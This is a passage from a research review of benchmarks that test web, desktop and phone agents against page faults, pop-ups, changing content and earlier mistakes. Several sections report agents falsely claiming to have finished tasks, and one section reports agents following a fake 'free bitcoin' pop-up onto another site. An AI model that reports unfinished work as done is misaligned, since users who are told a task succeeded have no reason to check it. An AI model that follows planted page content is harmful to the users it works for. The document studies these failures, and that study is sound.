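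Exact repeats account for only a small part of the lost steps. If the counts cover all eight models, the 4,874 repeats recorded without a notice come to about four per run. Agents probably spent many of the other steps on variations of the same idea. The researchers' prompt told them to try another selector (a text pattern that identifies an element in the page's code) or adjust the coordinates when an action fails, but both still mean single-clicking the same button. Some of the failure may therefore come from the instructions, and a tester who reuses this set-up should try a prompt that also suggests a different kind of action.

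The notice raised the score for all eight models, but only by 5.1 points on average, compared with the 27.7 points that agents lost without it. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 10.5 points, Claude Opus 4.5 gained 10.1 and GLM-4.6V gained 0.3. Most agents did badly even when the page stated the hidden rule, so working out the rule is only part of the problem. Checkpoint scoring probably also enlarges the drop, because if the first button in a task needs a double click and the agent never manages one, it loses every later checkpoint as well.

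Bai and colleagues compared the number of tasks agents claimed to have completed with the number they had actually completed. Agents overclaimed even on the clean sites, and when controls needed a double click, they claimed up to 5.3 times as many successes as they achieved. Part of that increase comes from the drop in real successes, which raises the ratio even if agents make no more false claims. The false claims come from runs that ended before the step limit, since an agent that runs out of steps makes no claim. These failures are especially bad for users, because someone told that an order was placed has no reason to check.

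StressWeb shows how well agents find another way to proceed when something on a page blocks them. It shows less about backtracking, because agents don't need to undo a click that had no effect.

### A check with newer models

A later benchmark, *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tests whether the same weaknesses persist in 2026 models. It ran seven agent programs on 172 web tasks and 35 phone tasks, with 42 kinds of disturbance. Six of the programs used GPT-5.5 and one used Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had ten steps and three tries per task, and a task counted as completed if any try succeeded.

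Every agent did worse with disturbances. The best web agent, Self-Operating Computer, fell from 85.6% to 71.4%, and WebVoyager fell from 31.3% to 17.9%. Averaged by type, the losses as a share of clean success were:

- 16.0% for visual changes to how elements look or where they sit,
- 23.1% for controls that behave unexpectedly,
- 26.7% for misleading or contradictory content, and
- 35.3% for delays, interruptions and other timing faults.

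The small effect of visual changes fits with StressWeb, where page-code noise and distorted layout also did much less damage than unexpected behavior. *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) found a similar pattern in agents that reuse learned routines. Their success rate was 41.0% on sites without added disturbances, 35.2% with altered layout and page code, and 18.7% when dialogs blocked the page during the run.

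The figure for timing faults is less reliable. It includes incoming calls and notifications on phones, which reduced success to zero, but the benchmark has only 35 phone tasks for seven kinds of phone disturbance, or about five each. Without disturbances, both phone agents completed 40% of the phone tasks, so a drop to zero on one kind could mean that an agent failed just two tasks it would otherwise have completed. The ten-step limit may also make delays look worse, because an agent uses up steps while waiting for a slow page. The limit also rules out the long loops seen in StressWeb, and counting the best of three tries hides faults that an agent overcomes only sometimes.

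Wu and colleagues also measured how much an agent's path changed by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the clean run into the disturbed one, then dividing by the length of the clean run. Even when both runs succeeded, the average was 0.81, so the agent often reached the goal by a substantially different route. Some of this difference is ordinary variation, since two clean runs of the same agent would also differ. The detours can also do harm. The Claude agent avoided unsafe actions in 98.6% of its clean runs and 78.6% of the disturbed ones.

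### When the page changes between the look and the click

A model may need ten seconds or more to choose its next click, and most websites keep changing in the meantime. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DynWeb, a test set for this situation. It has nine simulated pages that change on a fixed schedule, and the researchers added five live websites that change on their own.

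In some cases the layout changes. A subscription box covers the link to an article, a rotating banner replaces one offer with another, or a late advertisement takes the place of the item the agent wants to buy. The live versions use the rotating banners on the eBay and Amazon home pages. In other cases a value changes. A plane ticket rises from $500 to $700, above the user's $600 limit, a rising share price falls, an item sells out, or a bid passes the user's maximum. The live versions use prices on Yahoo Finance and CoinMarketCap, and a Google Sheets document that other people are editing. The two remaining cases involve a one-time password that expires and a CAPTCHA, the puzzle some sites use to check for a human visitor, that times out.

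Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents in 14 cases. Seven acted on outdated information in all 14. The other three, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, did so in all but the five layout cases.

These three clicked by naming an element in the page's code, whereas the other seven clicked at screen coordinates. If the named element is gone, the click fails, which is much easier to recover from than a click that lands on an advertisement. An agent called Midscene reads the page's code but still clicks at coordinates, and it failed every layout case, so reading the code isn't enough by itself.

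This doesn't make clicking named elements safer in general. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the agents that clicked at coordinates lost relatively little performance when elements looked different from the start, while several that relied on named elements lost more. The agents differed in many other ways, so Wu and colleagues treat the pattern as exploratory. Naming elements also didn't help in the DynWeb cases where a price changed, because the agent had the right button but no longer had a reason to press it.

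The plane ticket case shows how a fault in the page turns into an agent error. The agent believes the ticket costs $500 when it clicks to buy. The purchase page doesn't display the new price, so the agent can't see that it has broken the user's limit. It now has the same problem as the agent that saved the wrong address, and it can recover only by going back to check the price again.

DynWeb scores only whether the agent takes the outdated action, not whether it recovers, so an agent that clicks an advertisement, notices and returns to the article gets the same result as one that stays on the advertiser's site. In two of the live cases, the agent must report a price that updates every few seconds, and it fails if the price has changed by the time it reports it. This is unreasonably strict, since a person would often fail too. The simulated changes follow a fixed schedule, so a fast enough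 model would finish before they happen.

### Checking the page before acting

Jiang and colleagues also tried two ways of preventing outdated actions in a December 2025 version of OpenAI's open-source sample agent. They ran each of the 14 cases ten times and counted a case as failed if the outdated action happened in any run. One was a warning in the agent's instructions to be careful about page updates, but the agent failed all 14 cases with or without it. Such a warning can't help much when the page changes after the model last views it.

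The other method was a program that watches the page while the model generates its next action. It records any added, removed or edited element and any change in an element's size. If it has recorded a change by the time the agent is about to act, it cancels the action and alerts the user. With this check, the outdated action never happened. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step and shortened the period in which a change could go unnoticed from about 10 seconds to 0.13. When the researchers timed page updates to fall near the click, 2 or 3 in 1,000 still went undetected.

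These results show that the check prevents wrong clicks, but not that the agent finishes its tasks, since an agent that never clicked anything would also score zero outdated actions. On a page with a rotating banner or a live share price, the program is likely to find a change at nearly every step and cancel nearly every action. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless updates can cause unnecessary pauses. A tester who adopts such a check should therefore report task success and how often the agent had to stop, alongside the number of outdated actions. The position check in OpenAI's newer sample code would catch a button that has moved but not a price that has changed, so it should interrupt the agent far less often.

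Canceling an action also isn't recovery, because the tested program then hands the problem to the user. An agent working alone would have to look again and choose a new action. Jiang and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, having a model compare each action's result with what the agent intended and make the agent plan again if they don't match. This would be closer to recovery and could catch the advertisement case. But it would require an extra model call at every step, and it wouldn't help with the plane ticket unless the agent opened a page that showed the price.

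### The same site in versions from different years

Websites also change over years, and an agent trained on today's designs may have trouble with others. For *TIMEWARP*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions. Five imitate web design from successive periods, and the sixth is a minimal design, which for the shop is the original WebShop page. The older versions have features such as a search box at the bottom of the page, and the fifth has pop-up advertisements. The data and the 103 test tasks are the same in every version, and each agent attempts every task three times in each version. The agents use small open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters.

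The effect of the design depended on what the agent was given to read. Qwen3-VL 8B, which accepts both text and images, scored between 20.4% and 27.8% across the six versions when it read the page's code. When it worked from screenshots with numbered labels on the elements, its scores ranged from 2.6% on the oldest version to 21.4% on the fourth. With plain screenshots it completed 0.6% of tasks overall, too few to measure any effect of the design. People completed about 97% of tasks regardless of the version.

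The 7.4-point gap between the best and worst versions with page code is weak evidence that the design matters. Each score rests on only 309 runs, so even if all six versions were equally hard, chance alone could produce an average gap of up to about six points. The 18.8-point gap with labeled screenshots is too large to explain that way.

Training on a single version of a site made agents worse on other versions. After training on only the oldest version, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 23.0% on that version but 9.7% on the fifth, where the untrained model scored 18.8%. After training on the first five versions, it scored 29.7% on the unseen sixth, compared with 23.0% for the untrained model. An agent's score on the site it trained on may therefore not show how much it depends on that site's design.

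In these experiments, the version stays fixed for the whole run, so the agent never has to give up something it has learned about the site. The pop-up advertisements in the fifth version appear partway through a run, but the benchmark doesn't separate their effect from the effects of the other design changes. The tasks do require some recovery, because each site's search works differently and Ishmam and Marino expect agents to need to go back when a search finds nothing useful. But the score depends only on the final result, so it doesn't measure how often agents went back.

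The design could be adapted to test how agents handle a change partway through a task. All versions of a site share the same data and server program, so a tester could try switching the version after the agent has found its way around. The agent's history would then describe a search box that has since moved. The tester would need to compare the results with two controls, one run entirely in the old version and one entirely in the new, to tell whether the agent had trouble with the switch or just with the new design.

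### Swapping a single control

A change of version alters many things at once, so it is hard to tell what caused a failure. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) mostly changes one thing at a time. It has six imitation sites in Russian, including ones for train tickets, hotel search and groceries. A tester can replace one control with another that does the same job. On the train site, for example, the date control can be a pop-up calendar, the browser's own date field or a field for typing the date. The hotel site has four ways of setting the number of guests. The benchmark has 65 original tasks and 87 variants, of which 82 differ from their original in exactly one control or in the color theme.

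The sites record a typed event whenever a user or an agent does something meaningful, such as choosing a date or adding an item to the basket. All versions of a control produce the same event, so one checker can score every variant. The effect of swapping in a particular control is $s_o - s_v$, where $s_v$ is the success rate on the variants with that control and $s_o$ is the success rate on the original versions of those tasks.

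Emelyanov and colleagues define this measure of a swapped control's effect but don't report it, because their published WebPageBench results don't separate originals from variants. Small samples will be a problem for anyone making the comparison. The hotel site supplies 37 of the 87 variants from only eight original tasks, so with one run per task, a single extra success would move the score on those originals by at least 12.5 points. As in TimeWarp, the change is in place before the run begins, so the benchmark doesn't test changes partway through a run.

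The published results include how often agents claimed success as well as how often they succeeded. Across all 152 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna declared every task finished in the OpenManus harness but completed 59.2% of them. In another harness, OpenHands, it declared 63.8% finished and completed 62.5%. Gemini 3.8 Flash in OpenHands completed 57.2% but declared only 46.1% finished. Because the tasks mix original and swapped controls, these differences don't measure the effect of altering a page. They suggest that the false claims in StressWeb may depend partly on how the harness lets an agent stop, so a tester should compare claims between clean and altered sites only within one harness.

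The event log also affects what counts as recovery. For quantities, the last entry counts, so an agent that puts three lamps in the basket and then corrects the number to two passes a task that asks for two. For most other choices, any matching entry is enough, in any order. An agent that selects the wrong train fare and then the right one rightly passes, but so does one that switches from the right fare to the wrong one, unless another condition catches it. Checking the ticket it bought would show the mistake.

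## Testing with pop-ups, closed dialogs and failed page loads

An agent can still click a checkout button that has moved, but if the checkout page fails to load, it has nothing to click, and the usual fix is to reload the page. Kara and colleagues tested whether agents do this by running three existing benchmarks through their WAREX proxy.

### Pages that fail to load

The proxy inserted three faults, each in separate runs:

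- Network error: the proxy waits ten seconds and then shows an error page instead of the site, as if the connection had dropped.
- Server error: the proxy returns error code 500, which a site sends when something has gone wrong on its own side.
- Late scripts: the proxy holds back the page's JavaScript files for ten seconds, so some buttons and images look broken or don't work yet.

Kara and colleagues expected agents to reload the page in all three cases, as a person would. They tested agents on 660 WebArena tasks, 643 WebVoyager tasks on live sites such as Amazon and ESPN, and 112 tasks from REAL, a set of imitations of well-known sites. Each benchmark had its own agent program, but the main experiments all ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the results show how one older model behaved.

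For the network and server errors, the researchers also tried a longer prompt that described what temporary errors look like and told the agent to reload the page "rather than using Google".

| Benchmark and fault | Success | Success with reload prompt | Steps per task | Steps with reload prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, no fault | 12.4% | n/a | 12.6 | n/a |
| WebArena, network error | 3.7% | 7.1% | 3.2 | 6.4 |
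| WebArena, server error | 5.3% | 9.0% | 3.0 | 7.8 |
| REAL, no fault | 17.0% | n/a | 18.6 | n/a |
| REAL, network error | 4.5% | 3.6% | 6.3 | 19.0 |
| REAL, server error | 7.1% | 8.9% | 12.8 | 19.7 |
| WebVoyager, no fault | 42% | n/a | 17.1 | n/a |
| WebVoyager, network error | 2% | 41% | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| WebVoyager, server error | 30% | 41% | 19.4 | 18.1 |

The "no fault" rows come from runs that used the proxy but inserted no faults. These runs did about as well as runs without the proxy. For WebVoyager's server errors, the paper's text gives the prompt's gain as 0.25%, but the full results show a rise from 30% to 41%.

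Agents responded to network errors in two ways. On WebArena, runs with a network error lasted about three steps instead of 13 because the agent quickly declared the task impossible. On WebVoyager, they were longer than normal, averaging 24 of the 30 steps allowed. A tester who sees the success rate collapse should check the length of the failed runs, since an agent that quits early needs a different fix from one that keeps going without making progress.

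### A missing habit or a missing ability

The reload prompt helps show why the agents failed. If an agent recovers when told to reload, it was already able to recover but did not reload on its own. One measure of this is the share of lost success that the prompt restores, $(p_r - p_f)/(p_0 - p_f)$, where $p_r$ is success with the fault and the prompt, and $p_0$ and $p_f$ are, as before, success from a clean start and with the fault alone. Under network errors, the prompt restored about 98% of the loss on WebVoyager, 39% on WebArena and none on REAL.

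The WebVoyager result is the clearest case of an agent lacking a useful habit, though the agent program may have been as responsible as GPT-4o. Kara and colleagues explain that the program sends the agent to Google when it meets an error. That works after a server error, because Google still loads, but not when the connection itself seems to be down. They suggest that GPT-4o realised this and reported the task as impossible, but that is hard to reconcile with runs that lasted 24 steps. The new prompt told the agent to stop using Google, so it may have helped by cancelling a bad instruction as well as by adding a good one.

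On WebArena, the prompt doubled the length of the runs, but they were only half as long as runs without a fault, so many agents probably still gave up early.

The results on REAL are harder to interpret. With the prompt, runs with network errors lasted 19.0 steps, about as long as normal ones, so the agents were no longer quitting early. But they completed four tasks, compared with five without the prompt. The agents may have been unable to get past the error, or the proxy may have repeated it on every reload, making the task impossible.

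Another possibility is that the agents did not recognise the network error page as the kind of error the prompt described. Two other models were given the same prompt on REAL. Qwen2.5-VL reloaded 90 times when the fault was a server error and twice when it was a network error. GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model that reads only text, reloaded 107 and 42 times respectively.

None of the seven conditions in this study tests the reload prompt on a site without faults, so a tester can't rule out that the prompt changes success even when there are no faults. A prompt that names the repair also helps only with faults its writer foresaw. In the double-click test by Bai and colleagues, the prompt suggested other ways to aim a click, but agents kept single-clicking.

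### Reload the page or ask for help

When GPT-4o met a network error on WebArena and declared the task impossible, it failed. In another benchmark, it would have been right to stop and report the problem. Yang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-Robust*, collected 5,318 recorded tasks from 392 websites and Windows programs, 200 of which contain one of seven common problems. For each problem they define the correct response:

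| Problem | Correct response in GUI-Robust |
|---|---|
| The last action had no effect | Report it, then repeat the action |
| Advertisement covers the page | Report it, then close the advertisement |
| Cookie notice | Report it, then accept the cookies |
| Page still loading | Report it, then wait |
| Login page | Report it and leave it to a person |
| CAPTCHA | Report it and leave it to a person |
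| No network connection | Report it and leave it to a person |

An agent that reloads after losing its connection passes the test by Kara and colleagues and fails this one. Both standards make sense in some settings. If a person is watching, reporting the fault causes little delay, but an agent that runs overnight should try a reload first. Before comparing success rates, a tester needs to decide which faults the agent should repair and which it should report, and tell the agent.

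GUI-Robust is also much stricter than a test on a working site. The agent sees recorded screenshots and succeeds only if every action and click position matches the recording. An agent that rejects the cookies therefore fails, although most users would be happy with that choice. The next screenshot comes from the recording whatever the agent does, so the agent never has to recover from a wrong click.

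Yang and colleagues tested five models on 302 normal tasks and 197 tasks with problems. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an open model trained to operate interfaces, completed 21.6% of the normal tasks and 4.7% of those with problems. CogAgent-9B, a similar model, completed 14.4% and 2.1%. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-72B each completed at most 1.3% of the normal tasks and none of those with problems.

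The three general models scored so low because they rarely found the right place to click. GPT-4o chose the right action 56.3% of the time on normal tasks and 55.1% on tasks with a problem, but it located the right element only about 2% of the time in both. Yang and colleagues conclude that general models notice problems better than specialised ones do. That is plausible, but the normal and problem tasks are different tasks, so comparing the scores doesn't measure how much the problems hurt performance.

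In one failure, UI-TARS was working on 58.com, a Chinese listings site, when a login page appeared. The model chose to click "58.com" instead of reporting the login page, and clicking it would have kept leading back to the same page.

### Telling a slow page from a broken one

When a page is half-loaded, an agent has to decide whether to wait or reload. A screenshot often doesn't show which is right, because a spinning icon looks the same whether the page will finish loading in two seconds or never.

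The chance that a page is broken grows with the time it has been loading. Let $q$ be the share of page loads that never finish, and $S(t)$ the share of the others that are still loading after $t$ seconds. Among the pages still loading at time $t$, the share that will never finish is

$$\frac{q}{q + (1-q)\,S(t)}.$$

Suppose 2% of page loads never finish and, of the rest, 10% take more than three seconds and 1% take more than ten. A page that is still loading after three seconds then has a 17% chance of never finishing, and one still loading after ten seconds has a 67% chance. Reloading would usually be a mistake after three seconds but right after ten. An agent can apply such a rule only if it knows how long it has waited, which it can't work out from a single screenshot.

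The harness often makes this decision. Many harnesses pause for a fixed time after every action and then take a screenshot. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* lists alternatives, such as SentinelBench, which waits until the page's code changes, and detectors that software testers have long used to tell when a page has finished drawing. After a fixed pause, the model may see a page that isn't ready. Waiting for a change avoids that, but it needs a time limit because a stuck page may never change.

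The effect of late scripts depends heavily on the software around the model. Delays of more than five seconds noticeably hurt the agents on WebArena and REAL, which control the browser through a program called Playwright. The WebVoyager agent uses Selenium instead, and got worse only with delays of more than 30 seconds. Its success rose by 2% with the ten-second delay in the main test. Kara and colleagues also point out that live sites load many scripts, so delaying five of them does less damage than on a simple imitation site. Testing with one delay on one kind of site may therefore reveal more about the software than about the model.

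On REAL's 112 tasks, GPT-4o reloaded pages 46 times, Qwen2.5-VL 37 times and GPT-OSS-20B 15 times. GPT-OSS-20B received no screenshots, so it couldn't see that a page looked broken.

*PrimBench*, a benchmark whose code is named WebStress (not to be confused with StressWeb), tests slow pages and broken ones separately. It has seven imitation websites, including an email client, a shop, a brokerage and a patient portal, with 519 tasks and 530 altered versions of them. In some versions, the server responds slowly or returns a temporary error. In others, the loading placeholder stays until the agent reloads or leaves the page. The developers describe the first kind as a test of patience and the second mainly as a test of backtracking. An agent that always waits will do well on the first and badly on the second, so a combined score would hide that weakness.

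In one example, an agent has to star an email, and the server rejects the first two attempts with a temporary error. If the agent clicks once and reports that it is done, it scores zero, because the checker looks at the server's record of the email.

The rate-limit fault is less convincing as a test of patience. After too many requests, the server refuses further ones and returns a message with the required wait time. But according to the documentation, the limit lifts after a set number of refused requests, so an agent that ignores the message and keeps clicking could get through sooner than one that waits as instructed.

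Repeating an action can also do harm. If clicking "Place order" seems to do nothing, the order may still be processing, and a second click may place another. It is safer to check the list of orders before trying again. *PrimBench* includes this trap too, with a submit button that submits the form twice if it is clicked again within a short time.

### Expired sessions and edit conflicts

Sometimes a site works properly but rejects an action. In one *PrimBench* fault, the agent's login expires after a set number of requests, and the site rejects everything until the agent logs in again. In another, the agent tries to save a record that has changed since the agent opened it, and the server rejects the save and sends back the newer version. The agent then has to reload the record, work out whether its own change still makes sense, and save again.

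The developers class both as tests of backtracking, by which they mean recognising that a path is blocked and trying another. Logging in again and carrying on doesn't necessarily return the agent to an earlier state, so it can be forward repair by the usual definition. An agent could therefore score well on backtracking here without undoing anything. The edit conflict is the harder of the two, because part of what the agent has learned about the page is out of date.

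The benchmark also includes a fault in which the site shows "Saved" but the server discards the change. The agent can discover this only by opening the record again, as with the wrong delivery address in the lamp order.

The scoring should catch some repairs that cause new damage, such as an agent ordering twice because the checkout was slow. The checker compares the server's records from before and after the run and deducts points for changes that the task didn't ask for. On a scale from 0 to 1, it deducts 0.15 for an unexpected change to a kind of record that the task involves and 0.20 for any other kind.

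The developers say a competent agent can overcome each fault in a limited number of extra steps, and they plan to support this by having people attempt both the original and altered tasks. The documentation lists eight models, including GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each tested with and without screenshots, but gives no scores. For now, the benchmark is more useful as a source of test designs than as evidence of how well agents perform.

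### Pop-ups with and without a close button

Kara and colleagues say, without giving numbers, that agents typically handle harmless pop-ups correctly, for instance by clicking the "x" in the corner. In StressWeb, however, pop-ups lowered the average score of eight newer models from 53.9% to 43.0%.

The type of pop-up probably explains much of the difference. Clicking an "x" takes one step and has no further effect, while StressWeb's pop-ups vary in their wording and buttons, so the agent has to read each one and choose. The two claims also concern different outcomes, since an agent can close every pop-up correctly and still run out of steps or lose track of its task. StressWeb's pop-ups added about 11 steps to the average run.

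A test on Android phones supports this explanation. *D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) set agents 152 tasks in eight real apps, including Amazon, Facebook and the Chinese shopping app JD.com, and interrupted them with low-battery warnings, lost connections, crashes, permission requests and update prompts. Each interruption appears when the text on the screen shows that the agent has reached a particular page. The agent's answer can affect what happens next. For example, if it grants a navigation app access to the phone's location, it lands on the phone's settings page and has to find its way back, but if it refuses, the app closes.

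In many of the interruptions, agents could simply press "Close". To see what happened when they couldn't, Chen and colleagues removed that option, so that an update prompt, for example, offered only "Install now". The agent then had to install the update and return to its task. They measured the share of tasks solved without an interruption that the agent also solved with one:

| Model | With a "Close" option | Without it |
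|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 96.2% | 41.3% |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 82.4% | 9.3% |

The two columns can't cover exactly the same tasks, because no single task count of this size would produce both percentages in a row. Harder tasks in the second column may therefore explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it, because the gap is so large.

The overall results for five models are less clear-cut. Chen and colleagues report the rates below. The numbers of tasks lost and gained are calculated from those rates and the share of tasks solved both times.

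| Model | Success, no interruption | Success, interrupted | Tasks lost | Tasks gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.3% | 68.4% | 32 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 69.1% | 60.5% | 35 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.1% | 46.1% | 49 | 14 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-72B | 50.7% | 39.5% | 40 | 23 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 59.9% | 27.0% | 55 | 5 |

GPT-4o solved 22 tasks with an interruption that it had failed without one, and the reverse happened on 35 tasks. An interruption is unlikely to make a task easier, so most of the 22 gains are probably ordinary variation between runs, and some of the 35 losses must be too. GPT-4o's drop of 8.6 points has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the true drop could be zero. The drops of 23 and 33 points for the two smallest models are clearly real.

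This variation also affects the paper's robustness score, which counts only tasks the model solved both times. GPT-4o scores 66.7%, but its retained success is 88% because that rate includes the tasks it gained. Comparing this benchmark with another requires knowing which of these two measures the other benchmark uses.

Agents can also click pop-ups they should avoid. Kara and colleagues added a pop-up to REAL that promised free bitcoin for clicking a large green "ACCEPT" button, which took the agent to another website. GPT-4o clicked the button in 109 of 112 tasks, GPT-OSS-20B in 110 and Qwen2.5-VL in 97. GPT-4o reported the task as impossible at the start in only three runs, and at some later point in 88. Some agents recognised that the site was fake and tried to leave, but they typically ended up on a different site from the one they had started on. Others continued the task on the fake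 site. One agent that was supposed to buy something from an imitation of Amazon searched for a laptop there instead.

The agents dealt with the pop-up by clicking its most prominent button, which looks competent as long as that button is harmless. A test that uses only pop-ups with a close button won't show whether an agent read the pop-up or just clicked the most prominent button.

### Windows that close and messages that vanish

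An interruption can also remove something the agent needs, such as its network connection. *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies nine everyday disturbances to each of the 369 OSWorld desktop tasks, which makes 3,321 test cases. Five of them affect what the agent sees: pop-ups, a changed screen resolution, marks across the screen, subtitles, and overlapping windows. Two imitate stray input, with an accidental click on a menu and a window that minimises itself. The last two change the state of the machine, by cutting the network connection or requiring a login. The agent has 15 steps per test case.

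Sun and colleagues report that even small disturbances can greatly reduce success. They also examined failures in runs by UI-TARS-1.5-7B. When a window disappeared, the model assumed its own previous action had caused this. After a stray click opened a menu, it turned to the menu instead of continuing to create a file. It clicked on pop-ups that weren't covering anything it needed, and it kept working as if it had a network connection when it didn't. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often each mistake occurs.

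An agent that blames itself for a window it didn't close may try to undo a correct action. Its false report of an error would also inflate a measurement of error awareness. Testers measuring awareness should therefore include runs in which a window closes by itself and the agent has made no error, and count how often the agent claims to have made one.

The opposite mistake is to assume that earlier work survived. In one of the phone tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o had typed a search term when the app crashed. It recognised the crash, reopened the app and returned to the search page, but then pressed the search button without retyping the term, and the task failed. Its history still showed the term as typed, and the search box now held a suggestion from the app.

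Some messages disappear before the agent can see them. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments*, built 149 desktop tasks in which something important may happen between two screenshots. In one, the agent presses "Login" and a "Cache Error" message appears and vanishes. The page needs a refresh, but an ordinary agent sees only that the login didn't work and keeps pressing the button.

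To the agent, this looks the same as a button that ignores clicks, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to reason. Liu and colleagues fix the problem by recording the screen as a video and giving the model a few selected frames. Their agent saw the message, clicked "Refresh" and completed the task. They report a significant improvement across the whole benchmark, which suggests that a tester who finds an agent repeating an action should check the screen recording for a message the agent never received.

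Brief messages are one of their four categories. The others are warnings that block the task, lists whose order changes while the agent works, and instructions that depend on something the agent recently did or saw. The last two can lead an agent to choose the wrong item without an error message. For example, if a new email arrives before the agent clicks, the second message in the inbox is no longer the one it meant to open.

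### Starting from an unexpected state

People often ask for help partway through a task, when a menu is open or half the work is done. *WorldGUI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in such situations, starting from 111 basic tasks in programs such as Excel, Adobe Acrobat and the Windows settings. It derives 500 more by carrying out some actions before the agent starts, while keeping the goal the same. People checked that each task was still possible.

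The preparation takes three forms. It can leave the program somewhere unrelated, so the agent needs extra steps to return. It can also complete part of the task, or make a small change such as opening a different tab or an irrelevant menu. In one example, the task requires a menu that is already open. An agent that follows its usual plan clicks the menu, which closes it, and the next step fails.

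In the May 2026 version of the paper, the best agent, which uses GPT-5.1, completed 67.6% of the tasks from the normal starting state and 41.0% from the altered ones. People completed 91.9% and 83.8%. (These averages are calculated from the paper's results for each type of program.) The agent's completion rate fell by about 27 percentage points and people's by about 8. The drop for people suggests that the altered versions are harder in themselves, but the added difficulty doesn't explain most of the agent's drop.

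| Altered start | Tasks | Success, GPT-5.1 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Program left somewhere unrelated | 255 | 34.1% |
| Small change to the interface | 130 | 43.1% |
| Part of the task already done | 119 | 52.1% |

The task counts add up to 504, not 500, so at least one of them is slightly wrong. The third row is the most surprising, because the agent succeeded less often when part of the work was already done than when it started from the beginning. Zhao and colleagues found that agents often failed to recognise that earlier steps were already complete.

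Their agent tries to prevent this by checking before each step whether to carry it out, skip it or rewrite it. With GPT-4o as the model, removing this check lowered success across all 611 tasks from 26.0% to 19.8%. Another check, which looks at the screen after each action and corrects mistakes, helped more, and removing it lowered success to 9.7%.

The agent has no record of the actions that produced the altered states, whereas GPT-4o was misled by its record after the app crash. A tester could combine the two situations by letting an agent complete half a task, closing the program or changing the program's state, and then letting the agent continue with its history intact.

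## Testing with wrong actions already taken

An agent that takes over a half-finished task has to work out what is left to do. If an earlier step was wrong, it also has to find the mistake and repair the consequences, usually without a warning. Researchers have tested this with errors one step old, up to five steps old and up to 25 steps old.

### One wrong step at a time

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-Reflection*, split recovery on a phone into three exercises:

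- Checking an action: the model sees two consecutive screenshots and a stated purpose, and judges whether the action between them achieved that purpose (1,206 questions).
- Undoing an action: the model sees an action with the screens before and after it, and picks the action that would reverse it from several options (420 questions).
- Trying again: the model looks for an element on a screen, learns that its first choice was wrong and makes another.

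The first exercise can catch a click that missed, but not a wrong decision. In the lamp order, if the stated purpose is "select the office address" and the second screenshot shows a tick beside the home address, the model only has to notice the mismatch. In a real run, though, the agent may have misread its instruction and meant to choose the home address. The click then did what the agent intended, so the correct answer to the exercise's question is yes, even though the address is wrong.

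The team also created errors for training. In some recordings, a model rewrote the goal so that a correct action became wrong. In others, the researchers inserted an action that does nothing, such as scrolling down at the bottom of a page. Nobody had pressed Back in these recordings, so the researchers assumed that pressing it would bring up the same screen as before the mistake. In both cases, the model has to respond one step after the error.

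### Up to five steps later

*GUI-RobustEval* (Bu et al., May 2026) uses real agent errors, starting from about 1,500 failed runs by 12 agents on OSWorld. Experts located the root-cause action, labeled the type of error and corrected any unrelated mistakes before it, so that each history contained a single error. The harness then replays the run and hands over to the tested agent 0, 1, 3 or 5 steps after the root cause. This produced 1,216 test cases, which would come from 304 failures if each one was used at all four handover points.

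The table shows eight of the 12 agents they tested. Success means completing the whole task, averaged over three runs.

| Agent | Success, depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Error awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 55.1% | 46.1% | 36.9% | 33.5% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-Flash | 54.9% | 44.6% | 34.5% | 32.1% | 63.9% |
| GPT 5.1 with Jedi-7B | 55.8% | 44.2% | 32.2% | 29.1% | 34.6% |
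| GPT 5.1 | 23.4% | 16.5% | 13.1% | 11.2% | 33.9% |
| RoTS-32B | 49.7% | 41.8% | 36.5% | 33.2% | 58.8% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 45.5% | 37.2% | 28.6% | 25.9% | 50.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 39.6% | 34.2% | 27.8% | 23.3% | 38.0% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 28.7% | 15.6% | 8.1% | 10.4% | 5.9% |

From depth 0 to depth 5, the success rates of all 12 agents fell by between a third and three quarters. The shared limit of 50 steps probably explains little of this, because an agent that takes over at depth 5 has only five fewer steps left. Bu and colleagues suggest that the additional wrong actions move the machine further from the goal, and that the longer history of wrong actions misleads the agent.

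The most useful comparison in the table is between GPT 5.1 alone and GPT 5.1 combined with Jedi-7B, a small model that finds the right place to click so that GPT 5.1 only has to plan. The two versions noticed errors about equally often, but the combined agent completed more than twice as many tasks at every depth. GPT 5.1 alone apparently failed many cases because it couldn't click accurately enough to carry out a repair or finish the rest of the task. A low post-error success rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an agent judges errors poorly.

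Bu and colleagues work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. RoTS-32B is their own model, trained on recoveries. Qwen3-VL-Plus judged awareness and also had the highest awareness score, an apparent conflict of interest, but human judgments matched its verdicts on its own answers 97% of the time.

### What depth 0 contains

The paper describes depth 0 in two ways, once with the error just made and once with only correct steps, so the first column is hard to interpret.

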